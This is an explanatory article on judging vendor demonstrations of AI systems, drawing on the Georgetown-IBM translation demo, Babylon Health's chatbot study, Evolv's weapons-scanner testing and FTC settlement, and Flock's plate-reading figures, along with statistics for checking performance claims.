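# How buyers and regulators can check vendor demonstrations of AI systems

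## What does a demonstration of an AI system show?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems, software that does work such as reading X-rays, translating documents or answering customers, usually demonstrate them before a sale. In a demonstration, the audience sees the system at work, but the vendor controls the cases it handles, the setting, the version used, or some combination of these. The vendor is the company that sells or licenses the system, or a developer promoting its own model. Because the vendor has arranged part of what the audience sees, a buyer or regulator has to work out how much of the performance would carry over to ordinary use.

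### The Georgetown-IBM translation of 1954

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's New York headquarters translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English before an audience of scientists and US government officials. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had organised the event with IBM. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences on to cards, and the machine translated each one in six or seven seconds. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the result "an unqualified success" and included Dostert's forecast that in five years, perhaps three, machine translation might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. Plumb's front-page *New York Times* article, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (1954), correctly gave the vocabulary as 250 words and added that there were "no foreseeable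 limits" to how many the device could store.

The program consisted of a dictionary and six rules. The dictionary had 250 entries, some of them whole words and others only stems or endings. Each entry had at most two English equivalents and a set of code numbers, which the rules used to choose between the equivalents or change the word order. For instance, the Russian *gyeneral mayor* has to become "major general". The entry for *mayor* had code 110, which made the program check the previous word for code 21. The program found code 21 on *gyeneral* and printed the two words in reverse order.

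Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who devised the rules, later published much of the dictionary and 49 of the sentences. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) uses these to divide the sentences into two groups. Most were about chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, such as "They obtain gasoline out of crude oil", and Garvin could have added more nouns to fit these patterns. The rest were about politics, law and military affairs. Journalists preferred to quote these, but their translation depended on codes that Garvin had devised for those specific sentences. Hutchins's longer account, *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, explains one of these codes. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean several things, including "appears" and "constitutes", and the program chose between these two by checking a code on the preceding word. Garvin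 gave the name Vladimir the code for "appears", so the machine correctly printed "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". Russian also uses this verb to say that someone is a director, and the same code would have wrongly produced "appears" in that sentence too.

The sample also left out much of ordinary Russian. It had no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and nearly every verb was in the third person. Russian has no articles, so any translator into English must decide where to put "the" and "a". Garvin mostly chose sentences whose English translations needed neither.

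The event was still genuine. The program ran, and nobody had carried out machine translation on a working computer before 1954. Dostert himself called it a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, and the press release included the caveat that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. Hutchins fairly describes the system as a "showcase" for attracting attention and funds, and it succeeded as one. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funded a full research project at Georgetown, providing about $400,000 over the first three years and nearly $1.5 million later. The new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

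By 1963 the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which were funding machine translation research, wanted their own assessment of it. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee, which became known as the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) began with what the government needed translations for. It printed the output of four systems on the same Russian article about space biology. One of them, essentially Georgetown's, left many words in Russian and translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". ALPAC also drew on an experiment in which people read physics documents in human translation and in raw machine output. With the machine output, they read 21 percent more slowly and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Human editing improved the text but made it more expensive than human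 translation. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside human translators charged $33. The government had spent about $20 million on the field in ten years, and the committee judged the early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

ALPAC then compared sentences from the 1954 system with the later output and remarked that the earlier ones read better, a comparison Hutchins criticises. They did read better, but the 1954 system had only been given sentences that suited it, while the later systems had to translate a real article. The committee partly acknowledged this by labelling the 1954 sentences as simple or selected text, but it still judged the later systems against output from a demonstration.

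### Three claims that a viewer may draw

A successful demonstration is evidence only that the system can do the task once. A viewer may also take it as evidence that the system does the task reliably, or that it will do the task with the buyer's cases, staff and equipment, but each of those claims needs its own evidence.

A single genuine success is enough to support that claim. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. According to the paper, testers need large samples to measure an agent's average performance, but not to find the upper limit of what it can achieve.

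A single demonstration cannot show how reliable an AI system is. A system that succeeds half the time will get through one showing half the time, and when it does, the audience cannot tell it from a system that never fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on each task in two standard test sets, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Their score for consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds, or always fails, scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores only 0.36, though a visitor who watches one attempt will most likely see it work. The agents mostly coped with technical faults such as a failed connection, but some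 did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded, which a rehearsed script will not reveal. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose far more than reliability did.

The gap between answering a question correctly once and answering it correctly every time persists on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8 percent.

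Repeating a demonstration on the vendor's premises does not test the system in the buyer's setting. The 1954 program followed fixed rules and would presumably have printed the same English each time it was given the same card, but it could not have translated a page of a Russian chemistry journal. For current systems, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automated testing in controlled conditions often overestimates how useful a system will be in real, changing ones. The reasons are less well established. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) hypothesizes that part of the shortfall comes from test scenarios that do not resemble the actual work, and adds that the most compelling examples tend to come up at practitioners' workshops, not in published research.

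### Five ways a showing can differ from ordinary use

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected fractures on wrist X-rays and drafts a short report on each. The company and its actions below are invented.

A vendor can choose easy cases for a demonstration. For example, the sales team for a system that detects fractures might bring thirty X-rays of badly displaced fractures, which a medical student could spot, and none of hairline fractures.

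If a system's output varies between attempts, the vendor can choose which attempt to show. For example, it might record the software drafting the same report ten times and play the best recording. Software that writes an acceptable report on only three attempts in ten will produce at least one acceptable report in ten attempts about 97 percent of the time.

People can do some of the AI system's work out of sight during a demonstration. For example, a radiologist in another room could correct each draft while the audience watches a progress bar.

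A vendor may have tuned the system specially for the demonstration, or may be showing a different version from the one it sells. For example, a hospital might send the vendor forty sample X-rays before the visit, and the vendor's engineers might adjust the software until it gets all forty right.

A demonstration can take place under easier conditions than the buyer's. For example, a technician may carefully position each wrist under a new X-ray machine for the demonstration, while the buyer's emergency department uses an old portable unit at night and some of its patients are wearing splints.

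The Georgetown-IBM event combined selected cases with special tuning, but it is less clear whether it also involved hidden help. *It's all done by machine* (Ubell, 1954), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported that no human mind intervened once the Russian words had gone in. That was true of the few seconds the machine ran, but Garvin had already made the difficult choices when he assigned the codes. Special tuning continued after the 1950s. According to Hutchins, it was not uncommon for promoters of later translation systems to write extra rules for the text they were about to demonstrate. They could often argue, with some justice, that customers would receive those rules too. That is a defence against a charge of dishonesty, but it does not help a customer whose documents need rules that nobody has written.

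### Putting numbers on performance

Vendors of systems that sort cases into two groups, such as broken and unbroken wrists, usually back up a demonstration with figures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct. The invented counts below illustrate all three for the fracture software, first on a set of X-rays the vendor put together and then in a clinic where breaks are less common.

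| | Vendor's demonstration | Buyer's clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken wrists, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Broken wrists, missed | 10 | 10 |
| Unbroken wrists, flagged | 5 | 95 |
| Unbroken wrists, not flagged | 95 | 1,805 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 49% |

In both columns, the software detects the same share of broken wrists and wrongly flags the same share of unbroken ones. But half of the vendor's X-rays show a break, compared with one in twenty at the clinic, where the many unbroken wrists produce 95 false alarms. As a result, about half of the clinic's alerts will be wrong, whereas 19 out of 20 were right at the demonstration. The table also favors the vendor by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed. If the demonstration set contained only obvious breaks, sensitivity would probably be lower at the clinic.

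Many systems give each case a score, and the vendor or the buyer sets the threshold for an alert. The AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that the system scores a random true case higher than a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose fracture-detection software gives three broken wrists scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unbroken wrists scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The broken wrist scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one broken and one unbroken wrist, so the AUC is 0.83. A buyer cannot tell from the AUC how many false alarms staff will face, because that depends on the threshold and on how common fractures are.

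### What a demonstration is good for

Watching a system at work is still useful because it can reveal things that accuracy figures don't measure. A radiographer at the fracture demonstration can see whether the alert appears before the patient has gone home, how many screens it takes to dismiss a wrong alert, and what happens to an image that the software cannot read.

Viewers' observations about the workflow are better treated as questions than as findings. Several reporters in 1954 saw that someone had to punch every sentence on to cards, and reasonably expected this to hold back practical use until machines could read print. But when ALPAC examined the Air Force's operation a decade later, it found that typing in the Russian was a very minor part of the cost, and that a large share went on assembling and reproducing the finished document with its figures and equations.

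A demonstration can also show that a system cannot do a task. If the software misses plain fractures on X-rays that the vendor chose, with the vendor's engineers in the room, a buyer has little reason to expect it to do better in a clinic. If a system's output varies, one bad run is weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results depend heavily on the examples and the wording of the request, which makes it hard to prove that a system cannot do something. But repeated failure under the vendor's own conditions is reason enough not to buy, even if the system might do better elsewhere.

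Viewers can also ask the vendor to run a case it did not bring. In September 1961, at a conference in Teddington, England, a company founded by a former member of the Georgetown project showed a system producing excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. When members of the audience asked to try other Russian texts, the demonstrators refused every request. Hutchins concludes that the demonstration was clearly deceptive.

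## How have vendors' demonstrations misled buyers?

The audience at Teddington saw the demonstrators refuse its requests, but buyers of more recent AI systems have often had less warning. Some learned what a demonstration had left out from a journalist, an accident or a document released by mistake. There are enough records to trace the claims of two companies, Babylon Health and Evolv Technology, from demonstration to ordinary use. Babylon, based in London, offered medical advice through a chatbot. Evolv, based in Massachusetts, sells weapons scanners to stadiums, hospitals and schools.

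### Babylon Health's event of 2018

On 27 June 2018, in a presentation livestreamed from the Royal College of Physicians in London, Babylon claimed that its symptom checker could diagnose common diseases as well as human doctors. A user typed in a complaint, and the chatbot asked about related symptoms, listed possible causes and recommended a course of action. According to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*, the claim relied on a study by Babylon, which had also tried the software on parts of the membership exam for UK general practitioners (GPs).

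Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, most of whom worked for Babylon, described the study in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018). Independent doctors wrote 100 vignettes, each describing an invented patient with a particular condition. Other GPs played the patients, answering questions from the software and from seven GPs hired for the experiment. The software handled all 100 vignettes, and each of the seven GPs handled between 47 and 78. A senior doctor who took no part in the role play then set a range of acceptable advice for each vignette.

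| | Software | Doctors' average | Doctors' range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct condition was on the list | 80.0% | 83.9% | 64.1–93.8% |
| Share of listed conditions that were correct | 44.4% | 43.6% | 33.9–56.5% |
| Advice was urgent enough | 97.0% | 93.1% | 88.2–100% |
| Advice was neither too urgent nor too relaxed | 90.0% | 90.5% | 85.7–94.1% |

The software and the doctors have similar averages, but six of the seven doctors listed the correct condition more often than the software did. The seventh, at 64.1 percent, pulled the doctors' average down. The software did better on urgency, where only one doctor beat it. Software that sent everybody to hospital would get a perfect score on that measure, so the last row matters too. In that row, the software roughly matched the doctors.

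The quality ratings varied by rater. The senior doctor, who did not know which lists came from the software, rated 83 percent of its lists "okay" or better, which was within the range for the doctors' lists. One of Babylon's own GPs rated only 52 percent of the software's lists that highly, compared with at least 76.9 percent of each doctor's. Razzaki and colleagues suspected that some raters disliked long lists. After they adjusted the software to produce shorter ones, the in-house GPs' ratings improved markedly.

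Babylon's team disclosed all of this, along with several choices that made the test easier than seeing patients in a GP surgery. Every vignette described a condition that the software already covered, which excluded skin conditions, pregnancy and children's illnesses. GPs played the patients because the team wanted the vignettes interpreted accurately, even at some loss of realism. Real patients may leave out details that a GP knows are important, or describe them badly. The team also tested a new version of the software that Babylon had not yet released. The study therefore had three of the five differences from ordinary use: selected cases, easier conditions and a version that customers did not have.

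Viewers of the livestream heard the claim about matching doctors, but not the limits stated in the paper. In a footnote, Razzaki and colleagues wrote that they used "diagnosis" only as shorthand and were not suggesting that the chatbot provided one. They concluded by calling for larger studies in real settings.

The Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association questioned Babylon's claims, as did the Royal College of Physicians, which had hosted the event and helped with the study. In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a critique in *The Lancet*, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) found no convincing evidence that the software could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and thought it might do significantly worse. Fraser and Wong had already helped *Wired UK* compare several symptom checkers in 2017, when Babylon's came last at identifying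 common illnesses.

Babylon replied that it stood by its science and that some media outlets might have misinterpreted its claims. It also called the study a "preliminary piece of work" with a small sample of doctors. Megan Mahoney, a Stanford researcher and co-author, told Undark that the study was "great for an internal validation study" but that she would never consider using the software in a medical practice on that basis alone. Her view seems the fairest, since the critics showed that nobody had tested the software on real patients, not that it was worse than doctors. Patients were using it anyway, and by the time Undark reported, Babylon counted more than 1.7 million uses of the symptom checker.

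Once the chatbot was public, outsiders could test it with their own cases. An anonymous National Health Service consultant entered the case of a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea, once as a woman and once as a man. The software suggested depression or a panic attack for the woman, but for the man it also suggested serious heart problems and advised going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance. Babylon acknowledged that bias is an issue in health care but defended its software's performance. One pair of cases cannot give an error rate, but it revealed a difference that the study's averages could not show.

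### Evolv's stadium test

Evolv's main product, Express, is a walk-through scanner. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects, and software flags those that might be weapons. A guard's tablet shows where on the person to look. Evolv advertised that visitors could keep walking with their pockets full, so a venue would need fewer guards than with metal detectors. Evolv promised "Weapons-Free Zones" on its website, and its chief executive, Peter George, said its systems had the signatures of all the weapons "that are out there".

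In March 2022 Evolv announced a score of 2.84 out of 3 from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. It called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party" and the results "third party validation". Its post emphasised that the conditions were ordinary. The scanners had screened a real crowd at a Columbus Crew soccer match in Ohio on a cold night, with the usual security staff and no special adjustments. NCS4 had chosen the three evaluators, all experienced security professionals.

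If that account is right, the test setting was much closer to ordinary use than a sales visit. Evolv influenced the scoring and the published report. IPVM, a firm that analyses security equipment and has long criticised Evolv, obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes a draft agreement that names Evolv as the sponsor, and two people familiar with the costs put the fee at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two luncheons at NCS4 events, at a listed price of $10,000 each. Neither Evolv nor NCS4 disclosed the payments when the report came out.

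NCS4 sent Evolv a scoring template in July 2021. Evolv wrote the first draft of the criteria and delivered the final version the day before the test that October. An NCS4 director found the list a bit short and suggested adding whatever the company often showed in its demos. The finished list covered 41 areas, including working LED lights and an icon for connection status. A scanner could fail seriously in some areas and still get a high average. If all areas counted equally, a scanner that scored zero on two and full marks on the rest would average 2.85 out of 3.

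NCS4 and Evolv produced a short report for the public and a longer one that Evolv controlled. The public report gave only an average for weapons detection, without separate results for knives and guns. The university later released the longer report to IPVM by mistake. According to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*, Express missed 42 percent of large knives in 24 walk-throughs. IPVM reports a detection rate of 53 percent across all the knives tested and zero for some types. The scanner did much better with guns, and NBC Chicago reports that it detected most of them but missed two micro-compact handguns.

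IPVM found at least 14 drafts of the report. In one, an Evolv executive changed "will" to "may" in a statement that umbrellas and similar items will cause false alerts. Comments from evaluators who wanted Evolv to be open about the poor results also disappeared. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm, but NCS4 kept it. Another score that Evolv had called low, a 2.0 for a feature that tests sensitivity settings, became "N/A".

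Evolv's marketing chief told IPVM that the company had only commented on drafts and had never requested changes to scores, which is hard to reconcile with her own email. She also argued that publishing the details would show attackers how to get weapons past the scanners. That is a real concern and a reason to share such results with buyers in confidence, but it does not explain why Evolv called a test it had paid for "fully independent".

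NCS4 said that its evaluators had approved any changes to their comments, and that it had dropped the 2.0 because the evaluators had not adequately observed the feature. It described the programme as third-party reporting on "demonstration capabilities", using criteria that the vendor approves, and said that its reports record observations and are not a "validation of capabilities". By that description, Evolv had presented a demonstration as a validation.

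### From the stadium to the schools

Evolv's biggest new market was schools, where the scanner is harder to use. Students carry laptops, binders and metal water bottles, and school officials may worry about knives as much as guns. A good result at a stadium entrance did not show how well Express would work in schools, although Evolv suggested in its post that a scanner that worked at a major stadium was worth discussing for smaller facilities.

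The school district of Utica, New York, bought Express scanners for 13 schools in March 2022 as part of a $3.7 million system. On 31 October a student walked through one at Proctor High School with a knife (seven inches long according to US regulators, more than nine according to the BBC) and then stabbed another student several times. After an investigation the superintendent, Brian Nolan, said Express "was not designed to detect knives". The district later found knives on three more students in schools that still had the scanners, each time because somebody had reported the student. All three said they had walked straight through the scanners.

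A demonstration at a single setting would also have hidden how often Express raises false alarms at higher sensitivity. Guards can adjust the sensitivity, and according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), school officials raised it after the stabbing and got a false alarm rate of 50 percent. The FTC does not define the rate in its summary, but it presumably means that the scanner wrongly flagged about half of the people walking through. In 2023, Evolv introduced a new setting to catch more knives, but warned that the scanner would still miss some and raise more false alarms, and that schools might need extra staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand, which brought back much of the work that the scanner was supposed to remove.

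A vendor could honestly show a crowd of students walking through a weapons scanner with hardly an alarm at a low sensitivity setting, then show the scanner catching a knife at a high one. A buyer who sees both demonstrations may wrongly conclude that the scanner can do both at the same setting. The buyer needs to know how many knives it catches and how many students it wrongly stops at a single setting, with the bags that students normally carry.

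Some districts did not have the longer NCS4 report when they bought Evolv's scanners. The school district in Columbus, where the test took place, told a local television station that it had not received a copy before its purchase. Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina had spent about $16.5 million with Evolv, and neither the district nor the company would tell the television station WCNC Charlotte exactly when the district learned of the results. The district said that it knew the scanners' strengths and shortcomings by August 2022, four months after first installing them. Evolv's position was that customers could see the report if they asked, but they could not ask for it unless they knew that a longer report existed.

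Charlotte then became part of Evolv's sales effort elsewhere. In March 2023 Katy DeFerrari, chief of staff of the public school district in Louisville, Kentucky, travelled there with an Evolv saleswoman to see the scanners in use. Louisville Public Media's *How a tech company steered JCPS into a multimillion-dollar weapons detection deal* (2023) follows the sale through the district's emails. Visiting a customer that uses the scanners provides better evidence than visiting a vendor's showroom, because the staff and students are real. But the saleswoman was present, and a visitor watching students arrive on an ordinary morning can't see which knives the scanners miss.

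Over two weeks that month, DeFerrari and the saleswoman worked on the proposal to Louisville's school board. DeFerrari asked Evolv to describe the limitations of its technology. In her April presentation, she mentioned one, that Chromebooks, water bottles and umbrellas set off the alarm, but not the news reports that Evolv had paid for the NCS4 test and edited the results. When a board member remarked that there was little or no research on whether the scanners worked, the saleswoman wrote to DeFerrari that she hoped to "squash this inaccuracy". She supplied company blog posts and cited a Department of Homeland Security designation, which the department grants after reviewing information from the company, without necessarily testing the product.

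The district held several demonstrations of Evolv's Express scanner at Butler High School in May. A firm selling a rival scanner, CEIA Opengate, had given staff a virtual demonstration the previous October. The firm repeatedly asked to show its scanner to DeFerrari or the board, but DeFerrari referred it to the tender. Its sales chief estimated a five-year cost of about $3 million, against $17 million for Evolv. The tender's specifications matched Evolv's equipment down to the position of the lights. The rival scored best on price but worst on matching the specifications, and an Evolv reseller won a two-year contract worth $11.7 million.

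A district spokesperson called the process fair and customary. She said that the rival's bid lacked some required information, that no company had appealed, and that staff had also visited a district with another make of scanner. But the district never tested the two products at the same entrance with the same bags and hidden test weapons. That test could have shown whether Evolv's extra features were worth the difference in price.

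### The New York subway pilot

New York City promoted and used Evolv's Express scanner in the subway, a setting the company had warned against. In March 2024 Evolv's Peter George told investors that subways were "not a place that we think is a good use-case". Techdirt's *FTC Orders ‘Gun Detection’ Tech Maker Evolv To Stop Overstating Effectiveness* (2024) quotes the reason he gave, interference with the railways. In July, Mayor Eric Adams displayed a scanner at a lower Manhattan station, announced a 30-day trial and called it "good technology".

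In late August, after the trial had ended but before the results were published, Adams called it "very impressive". The police released the figures in October in a four-sentence statement. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, officers made 2,749 scans at 20 stations. The scanners raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. The police gave the false alarm rate as 4.29 percent, which is the number of false alarms divided by the total number of scans.

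A guard deciding how to respond to an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are correct. If each knife set off one alarm, 12 of the 130 alarms were correct, a positive predictive value of about 9 percent. The true figure may be lower, because the police would not say whether the knives were illegal blades or pocket knives that riders may carry.

The pilot could not show how many weapons the scanners missed. To find out, officers would have had to search people the scanner had cleared or send testers through with hidden weapons, and the police reported doing neither. Riders could also decline a scan and enter through another turnstile, so anyone with a gun could avoid it. Sommerfeldt, in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways*, quotes an investor in Evolv who defended the result by saying that "zero guns" had passed through. The data cannot support that claim, but they also cannot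 show that the scanner fails to find guns, since possibly nobody carried one through.

The low false alarm rate is also ambiguous. Donald Maye of IPVM suspected that the police had used a low sensitivity setting, because everyday belongings had set off the scanner more often in his firm's tests. A low setting would also make the scanner miss more weapons. Without knowing the setting, nobody can tell whether New York's 4 percent was an improvement on Utica's 50 percent or came from the same machine adjusted differently. The trial put Express into ordinary use, but the city published too little for another buyer to learn much from it.

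### The FTC settlement and the schools that kept the scanners

In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of deceptively advertising its scanner's ability to detect all weapons and ignore harmless items, and of falsely promising to cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. The complaint also covered the stadium test. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), it alleged that Evolv had failed to disclose that it helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored luncheons at NCS4's conferences.

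Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), took effect on 5 December. It bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, costs or test results unless it already holds reliable evidence for them. It imposed no fine, but it let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

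The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they could see how the scanner performed. But as the subway trial showed, 30 days of use may reveal a scanner's false alarms without revealing the weapons it missed. The order also excluded schools that had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added more after using the first ones for over 45 days.

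Evolv said it disagreed with the allegations. According to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*, the company argued that the FTC had challenged only how past marketing described its products, not their "core efficacy". That account is too narrow. The FTC did not ask for the scanners to be removed from schools, but its complaint alleged that they had missed weapons and flagged harmless items, which are failures of the product. Evolv also said it had always encouraged customers to test its technology independently.

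Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 school customers with the right to cancel kept their contracts, and that four had bought more scanners since the settlement. One security coordinator said that his district had compared several options, found Evolv superior and later expanded its fleet by half. Customers outside that group also had reasons to keep the scanners. Charlotte's schools found 31 guns in the 2021–22 school year and, after replacing random searches with scanners, only three by the spring of the next. In KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, a Utah district called Express an "effective deterrent".

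These districts may be right, because a scanner that finds most guns could discourage students from bringing them even if it misses many knives. But a drop in the number of weapons found could also mean that more get through unnoticed, and neither district's figures show which explanation is correct. Nor does a district that keeps its contract always have confidence in the scanners. Utica replaced the scanners at Proctor High School with ten metal detectors but kept the scanners in its other 12 schools because, Nolan said, the district could not afford to get rid of them.

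Evolv kept growing after the settlement, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). Shareholders had sued over its statements about the product, and in April 2026 a court gave preliminary approval to a $15 million settlement of their suit, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm.

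### What the cases share

Babylon and Evolv left a wrong impression without having to fake anything. Babylon's chatbot produced its lists, and Evolv's scanner found most of the guns at the stadium. The important limits were already written down in Babylon's methods section and Evolv's longer report, but the public heard a broader claim. Asking for the full test results, the criteria and the names of whoever paid for the test would have revealed much of what journalists later found.

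These systems' worst errors were also the hardest for customers to notice. A guard notices a false alarm immediately, but staff may never find out about a missed knife unless someone uses it or reports it. Similarly, a patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never learn that the advice was bad. Customers can therefore be sincerely satisfied with a system that misses a great deal.

These cases cannot show how often demonstrations mislead. They are well documented because something went wrong or critics went looking, and accurate demonstrations rarely lead to lawsuits or leaked reports. Estimating the frequency would require a set of demonstrations chosen before anyone knew how the products turned out. Reviews of a whole class of products partly avoid this selection bias. Olsen's *Study: Symptom checkers' diagnostic, triage accuracy is low* describes a review of ten studies covering 48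 symptom checkers. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first only 19 to 38 percent of the time. This suggests that symptom checkers like Babylon's were generally inaccurate, but it doesn't show how many of the 48 vendors had promised more than their products delivered.

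## How many trials does a performance claim need?

Evolv's scanner missed about ten large knives in 24 walk-throughs, which was enough to refute a promise of "Weapons-Free Zones". A perfect score would have been much weaker evidence, because a scanner that misses 12 percent of large knives still has a one in twenty chance of catching 24 in a row. Supporting a claim of near-perfect performance takes hundreds of trials, even though a handful can refute it.

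### Runs without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a share *f* of cases and the trials are independent, meaning that success on one does not change the chance of success on the next. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *f*)^*n*. Statisticians usually calculate the 95 percent upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *f*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). With about twenty or more trials, this is close to 3/*n*, which a buyer can work out during the sales meeting.

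| Trials, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A system that completes twenty trials without a failure may well be flawless, but twenty trials cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. A buyer who needs a rate below 1 percent, at the same confidence, has to see at least 299 trials without a failure.

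If one trial fails, the buyer needs 473 in total to support the same claim. The vendor cannot dismiss the failure as a fluke. Nor can it fix the fault and keep counting, because the earlier successes belong to a different version of the software. It can start again from zero, but only if it tells the buyer about every start. A system that fails 10 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of passing twenty trials in a row. If the vendor runs ten such series without telling the buyer, the chance that at least one has no failures is 73 percent.

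### One success in ten, or ten out of ten

If software succeeds on 30 percent of attempts, the chance that it produces at least one acceptable report in ten attempts is 97 percent (1 − 0.7^10). The chance that all ten reports are acceptable is about six in a million (0.3^10). AI researchers call the first measure pass@*k* and the second pass^*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
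| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

Which column matters to a buyer depends on what happens to the failures. A programmer who can run automatic tests on ten drafts of a program and keep one that passes should look at the middle column. A clinic that files every report the software drafts should look at the last column.

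The table uses the same chance of success for every attempt, but the chance often varies from case to case. One system might fail on a random tenth of its attempts. Another might always fail on one kind of case, which makes up a tenth of the total, and handle the rest perfectly. If a buyer runs each system once on a hundred varied cases, both will score about 90 percent. To tell them apart, the buyer has to run the same cases repeatedly. With ten runs per case, the first system will succeed every time on only about 35 percent of cases, and the second on about 90 percent. The second is also easier to use, because staff can learn which cases not to give it.

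### When true cases are rare

At the vendor's demonstration, 95 percent of the fracture software's alerts were correct, but only 49 percent were correct at a clinic where one X-ray in twenty showed a break. At a clinic where one X-ray in a hundred shows a break, only 15 percent would be correct, even with the same sensitivity of 90 percent and specificity of 95 percent. Among 10,000 X-rays at that clinic, 100 would show breaks, and the software would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 5 percent of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms, so 90 of its 585 alerts would be correct.

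The software would need a specificity of about 99.1 percent for even half of its alerts at that clinic to be correct. Raising specificity from 95 to 99.1 percent, a difference of about four percentage points, would cut the false alarms from 495 to 90.

A vendor has a good reason to fill a test set with true cases, because measuring sensitivity on 100 broken wrists at this clinic would otherwise require collecting 10,000 X-rays. But the buyer has to recalculate any figure about alerts using the clinic's own share of breaks before believing it.

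### Flock's 96 percent and Roseville's 71 percent

Two figures for the same product can differ widely, as a dispute over licence-plate cameras in California shows. Flock Safety leases roadside cameras to police departments. Its software reads passing plates and sends an alert when one is on a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles. According to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026), which quotes a Business Insider investigation, Flock says its cameras read more than 96 percent of characters correctly in optimal conditions. Police in Roseville found that the software had misread the plate in 71 percent of the alerts they received in 2023 and 2024.

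Flock's accuracy figure for its license plate cameras and the error figure from Roseville are percentages of different things. *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* (Hughes, 2026) contrasts Roseville's numbers with Flock's claims, and Forrester's *Rules Of The Road* describes a "gap between 96% accuracy and 71% inaccuracy". Flock's figure is the share of characters read correctly. The Roseville Police Department counted 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, of which 1,011 were misreads and 416 were correct. The 29 percent that were correct is a positive predictive value, which leaves out every vehicle that passed without setting off an alert.

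Both figures can be true. A standard California plate has seven characters. If the software reads each one correctly 96 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it reads the whole plate correctly 75 percent of the time (0.96^7). Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by a public relations firm, makes this calculation and notes that Flock has elsewhere claimed to read 93 plates in 100 correctly. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm representing residents who are suing two cities over such cameras, also reports that claim. Red Banyan says Flock has never publicly reconciled the two numbers.

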